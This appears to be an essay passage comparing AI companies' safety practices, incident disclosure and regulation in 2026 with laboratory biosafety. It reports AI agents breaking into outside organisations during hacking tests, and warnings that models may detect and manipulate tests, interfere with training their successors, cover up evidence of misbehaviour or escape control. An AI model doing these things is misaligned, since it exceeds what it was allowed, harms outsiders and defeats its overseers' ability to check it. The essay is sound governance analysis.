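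The largest difference is that a capable model may tamper with its own containment. A virus can mutate, but it can't notice that someone is testing it, or find a flaw in its containment and plan how to exploit it. Anthropic warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and that a model used widely inside an AI company could interfere with the training of its successors. Claude has already broken into outsiders' computers, in incidents that Anthropic at first attributed to a misconfiguration.

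This undermines the six-step assessment that laboratories use, because each step assumes that the evidence about a hazard is independent of the hazard. AI companies increasingly use their models to do research and review code, and Anthropic plans to have AI search the company's development records for signs of trouble. Anthropic recognises that AI might eventually produce much of the analysis in its risk assessments, and recommends that developers then treat the evidence itself as suspect. Developers could use one model to check another's work, but models with similar training might share the same faults, just as one mistake could defeat all of Fouchier's precautions.

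## Whether AI safety rules face the same incentives

AI companies, like laboratories, have budgets and reputations to protect and rivals to compete with. Several of them had accidents with their own models in 2026, so it is now possible to check whether the incentives that weaken safety in biology also affect AI. The record of these accidents covers less than a year and comes mostly from the companies themselves, so it is better evidence that an incentive exists than of how strong it is.

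### Harm to outsiders

A pathogen usually threatens the laboratory worker first, but an engineer who sets up an AI test carelessly is in no more danger from it than anyone else. A global catastrophe would harm her too, but that gives her little extra reason to check the settings again. Laboratory workers skip precautions even when their own health is at stake, so AI staff, who lack that motive, probably need firmer rules.

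The accidents of 2026 mostly affected outsiders. Several companies tested how well their models could hack, but the tests were set up in a way that let the models reach real computer systems. Claude broke into three organisations, Google's Gemini into three companies and Meta's Muse into one, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

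A large AI company has more to lose than a laboratory. In the earlier cost model, the laboratory bore only $10 million of a $10 billion loss. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, so a court could make it pay for much more of the damage it caused, but only if the law holds it responsible. Amodei wants any new law to leave companies liable for careless harm even when they have followed the safety rules, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Victims would still have to prove which model had harmed them, and the worst outcomes would cost more than any company could pay.

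### Companies that assess themselves

An investigator decides what to tell her biosafety committee about an experiment, and an AI company has similar control over what outsiders learn about its models. Amodei admitted in a September essay that with Anthropic's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026), who grades companies on what they disclose, considers this the most important line in the essay.

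Outside review has already changed what Anthropic publishes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version as a result. METR's November review was harder for outsiders to use because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

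Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger (*ETV Bharat's Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls (2026)*). He may be right, but the cuts also protect the company's commercial secrets, and without seeing the evidence, a reader can't tell which purpose a particular cut served.

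In October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk staff. They can publish without the company's approval, although Anthropic may remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). So far only METR has this much access. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI has promised a similar scheme.

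METR is more independent than most university biosafety committees. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But a biosafety committee can refuse to approve an experiment, while METR can only publish its opinion. METR also depends on the companies for continued access.

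Other evaluators may have more complicated interests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. One of Anthropic's partners is Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for their work.

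Giving outsiders this much access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year, though the key only gave access to models that were already public. A thief who wanted an unreleased model might find it easier to attack an evaluator than the company that developed it.

### Competition on speed

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI caused much of the increase. On benchmarks, the company appeared to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR collected its data between mid-August and late October, and Amodei called for the industry to slow down in the middle of that period. This shows that a call for restraint changes little by itself, but not that Amodei was insincere, because Anthropic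 had not yet reached the date in November when it planned to start training its next model.

According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its October share-sale prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic gave up any safety measure. But it describes the same pressure that leads a grant applicant to choose BSL-2.

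The waiting period Anthropic announced in November is a clearer sign of the pressure. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to investors and competitors. If a company produced a new frontier model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would take up about 12% of the cycle, and a 90-day wait 75%. A company that voluntarily waited 90 days would quickly fall behind one that didn't wait, whereas a law would delay both.

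Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. In his November essay, he says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, but OpenAI's promise to admit outside evaluators is consistent with his account. University laboratories have less of this kind of competition, because students rarely choose a supervisor for her laboratory's safety equipment.

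### Late and partial reports

In June an OpenAI agent gained access to Australian government files, but the public did not learn of it until September. Google disclosed Gemini's May intrusions in September too, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Both delays were shorter than the year Texas A&M University took to report a confirmed infection, but Google, like Texas A&M, made its disclosure after an outsider had asked questions.

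A company may not know what its models have done, so a delay does not prove that it was hiding something. Hugging Face detected the July break-in about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. When agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, the outside evaluator Transluce saw similarities with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents but could not confidently attribute the attempts to them. People investigating laboratory infections often face the same difficulty, because they have a sick person but no known accident.

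AI companies have one large advantage over laboratories, because computers can record every action a model takes. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched the records of 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, or about one for every 47,000 runs. Few laboratories could calculate a comparable rate for needle sticks. But the rate applies only to those tests, and the search could have missed an intrusion if the records were incomplete. METR has warned that AI systems are beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, so companies need to protect the records from the models as well as from thieves.

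Anthropic disclosed its three cases nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta's case became public the following week. Silence may have become riskier than disclosure, as it may have for laboratories when select agent reports rose after the Texas A&M suspension. The first disclosure may also have prompted other companies to check their own records. Either way, the run of disclosures is weak evidence that accidents became more common that summer.

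The investigation of the Hugging Face breach produced more than a company statement. METR published its own account in August, and its president gave written testimony to the US Senate on September 30. METR depended on OpenAI's cooperation, whereas a laboratory that had released a pathogen would normally face an official inquiry with legal powers. But METR reported within about six weeks, much sooner than the official report on the Birmingham smallpox outbreak reached the public.

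### Rules that soften when they bind

Biologists have often relaxed containment after learning that the work was less dangerous than they had feared, as they did with recombinant DNA and SARS-CoV-2. By contrast, WHO let the Birmingham laboratory continue below WHO standards because the laboratory had given assurances and was due to close soon.

Some changes to AI rules look more like the Birmingham decision. In February, as its models were becoming more capable, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, partly because of competition. The US government has also softened a planned rule. A draft executive order that became public in May 2026 would have given it 90 days to review the most powerful models before release. President Trump delayed signing the order after the industry objected, and the version he signed allows 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the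 safety review he abolished*. Thirty days may be enough, but the reported reason for the change was lobbying rather than new evidence about how long the tests take.

Some evidence also goes against this pattern. Just before its share sale, when the news could have alarmed investors, Anthropic announced that it had reached its research threshold, but by then reaching the threshold no longer meant it had to stop. OpenAI's decision in September not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is stronger evidence, because the company gave up a product it had planned to sell.

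### Staff and safeguards

Laboratory scientists have been surveyed on whether they find safeguards a nuisance, but there is much less evidence about AI staff. It is unclear from the companies' short public accounts whether the careless test set-ups were slips, shortcuts or honest misjudgements.

Some staff at AI companies have pushed for more caution. According to KTVU, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers raised. Anthropic employees are among those who have warned that self-improving AI could escape human control. But the employees who speak publicly may not be typical. Unlike most laboratory technicians, many AI employees also own shares in their company, so they profit if it grows quickly.

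The safeguards are also becoming more burdensome. Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. This probably slows some research, as the entrance to a BSL-3 lab does, and engineers who think a restriction is pointless may look for ways around it. One obvious way around the 14-day rule is its exemption for work on safety and security. An engineer who wants to use the newest model could describe her project as safety research, and much research can honestly be described either way. She has the same kind of discretion as the virologist who attests that her experiment is not dangerous.

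Companies can build many of these restrictions into their software, so that they work whether or not anyone cooperates, as self-covering needles do in French hospitals. The blogger at Tech Trenches reached a similar view after one of his coding agents twice ignored a written rule. But the engineers who maintain the software can usually change it, and deadlines may give some of them a reason to loosen the restrictions.

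### The pauses of 2026 and what they cost

OpenAI's pauses in training are the best evidence that AI companies do not always follow their short-term interests. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and moved resources to safety. It stopped training again in late September, after its agents had probed government websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Training resumed on October 1, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* in The Insider, a Russian news site.

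Anthropic's delay is longer. It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January for its next model. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with security and safety by January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It also says it has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

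There is no public figure for the financial cost of these pauses. The clearest estimate of lost advantage concerns an earlier decision, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote that this had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. For the current delay, if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, six weeks without progress would set it back roughly as much as 12 weeks would have then. The real loss should be smaller, because the company is continuing its smaller experiments.

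Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay was reported, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. If customers and investors reward caution, pauses may cost companies less than they fear. But Anthropic released new models in September and November, so it had products to sell while it delayed the next one.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to start. The blogger still believes the delay is real, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Securities law may therefore provide some check on claims about safety, much as the False Claims Act does for scientists with federal grants.

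The AI pauses were also short compared with laboratory closures. OpenAI's pauses lasted a week or two, while the select agent programme kept the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick fully or partly closed for about eight months. OpenAI may have needed less time for repairs than the Army, which had to fix a waste plant, but OpenAI also decided for itself when its repairs were good enough.

Some critics think even a longer voluntary delay would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress. The United States is not many years ahead of China, so he thinks a long slowdown probably requires an international agreement. Laboratories have no close equivalent of this problem, because a country that enforces strict biosafety rules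 does not usually fear losing its military or economic position to a country that doesn't.

### Outside checks in December 2026

For most of this period, AI companies set their own safety rules. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and found that most risk management was still voluntary. That has begun to change, mainly in Europe and a few American states.

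| | Legal force | Who or what it covers | Inspection | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | General-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | The Commission can demand documents and test models | Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents without undue delay |
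| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Developers of the largest models, with most duties reserved for big companies | No routine inspections | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 1, 2027, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Large developers of frontier models | A new state office assesses developers and publishes yearly reports | Within 72 hours |
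| White House accord | Voluntary, with no penalties | The six companies that signed it | An outside auditor or evaluator | Auditors report to a committee of the company's board |

Illinois will add compulsory outside audits from 2028. Until then, American developers can choose whether to let auditors in. Unlike a duty to report, an audit lets an outsider look for problems that the company has missed or would prefer not to mention.

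The EU's powers are the closest to those of the select agent programme, since officials can examine a model and restrict or withdraw it from the market. But the law mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe. It applies much less clearly to models used only internally, and the July break-in involved an unreleased OpenAI model.

Reporting duties may also miss accidents like those of 2026. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The definition may therefore not cover a model that breaks into a company's computers during a test without hurting anyone, even though other companies could learn from such a near miss before anyone is harmed. Biological reporting rules are broader, because laboratories that hold select agents must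 report a spill outside the cabinet even if nobody falls ill.

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on September 29. The one-page document calls for internal controls, a company team that checks them, an outside evaluator and a board committee that makes sure problems are fixed. It names no federal agency to supervise the companies, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also sets no common method of testing, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). The accord is therefore weaker than the BMBL, which is also advice but gives every laboratory the same detailed text.

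Amodei has asked Congress to go further. Under his proposals, companies would have to disclose serious incidents and admit independent evaluators, and a regulator could extend the 60- to 90-day wait. States could still pass stricter laws in many areas. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so they may benefit from such laws, which is a reason to examine the details but would not make the rules useless.

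### Nuclear power, aviation or no comparison at all

Many people compare AI with nuclear technology rather than biology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Critics of the comparison say that nuclear weapons are a narrow technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. Experts also disagree more about the risks of AI than about nuclear risks, and AI is changing quickly.

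Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. Working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive, and old proposals for international control can make people take ambitious ideas more seriously. This is a fair defence of comparisons as a source of ideas. It gives less support to copying a rule from one field to another, which depends on the two fields being alike in the ways that made the rule work.

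The nuclear comparison is better than the biological one in at least one respect. Governments control nuclear weapons partly by controlling enriched uranium and plutonium, and several of the works in Hatz's review propose similar controls on advanced computer chips. Chips are expensive and few companies make the best ones, whereas a microbe can grow from a tiny sample. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched, and spending on safety can increase the risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

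After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear power companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Amodei uses similar reasoning when he urges every AI company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. But most American power companies at the time were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they had little to lose by sharing safety information. AI companies have much stronger reasons to keep secrets from each other.

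Aviation may be the better model for reporting accidents, since AI companies, like airlines, have detailed records and many routine operations to learn from. But aviation regulators have faced some of the same incentives. The US regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, which Boeing was developing quickly to compete with a new Airbus. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Self-assessment and competition on speed therefore also occur outside biology, and AI companies can have both even if AI systems are not much like microbes.

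The sceptics are right that no comparison with other fields can show how dangerous AI is or which safeguards will work. That requires evidence from AI systems and the companies that build them. A comparison can help people decide what to look for, as long as they also notice which protections are missing in AI. Airline pilots share the danger with their passengers, and virologists are often the first to be infected, so both have a personal reason to be careful that most AI engineers lack.
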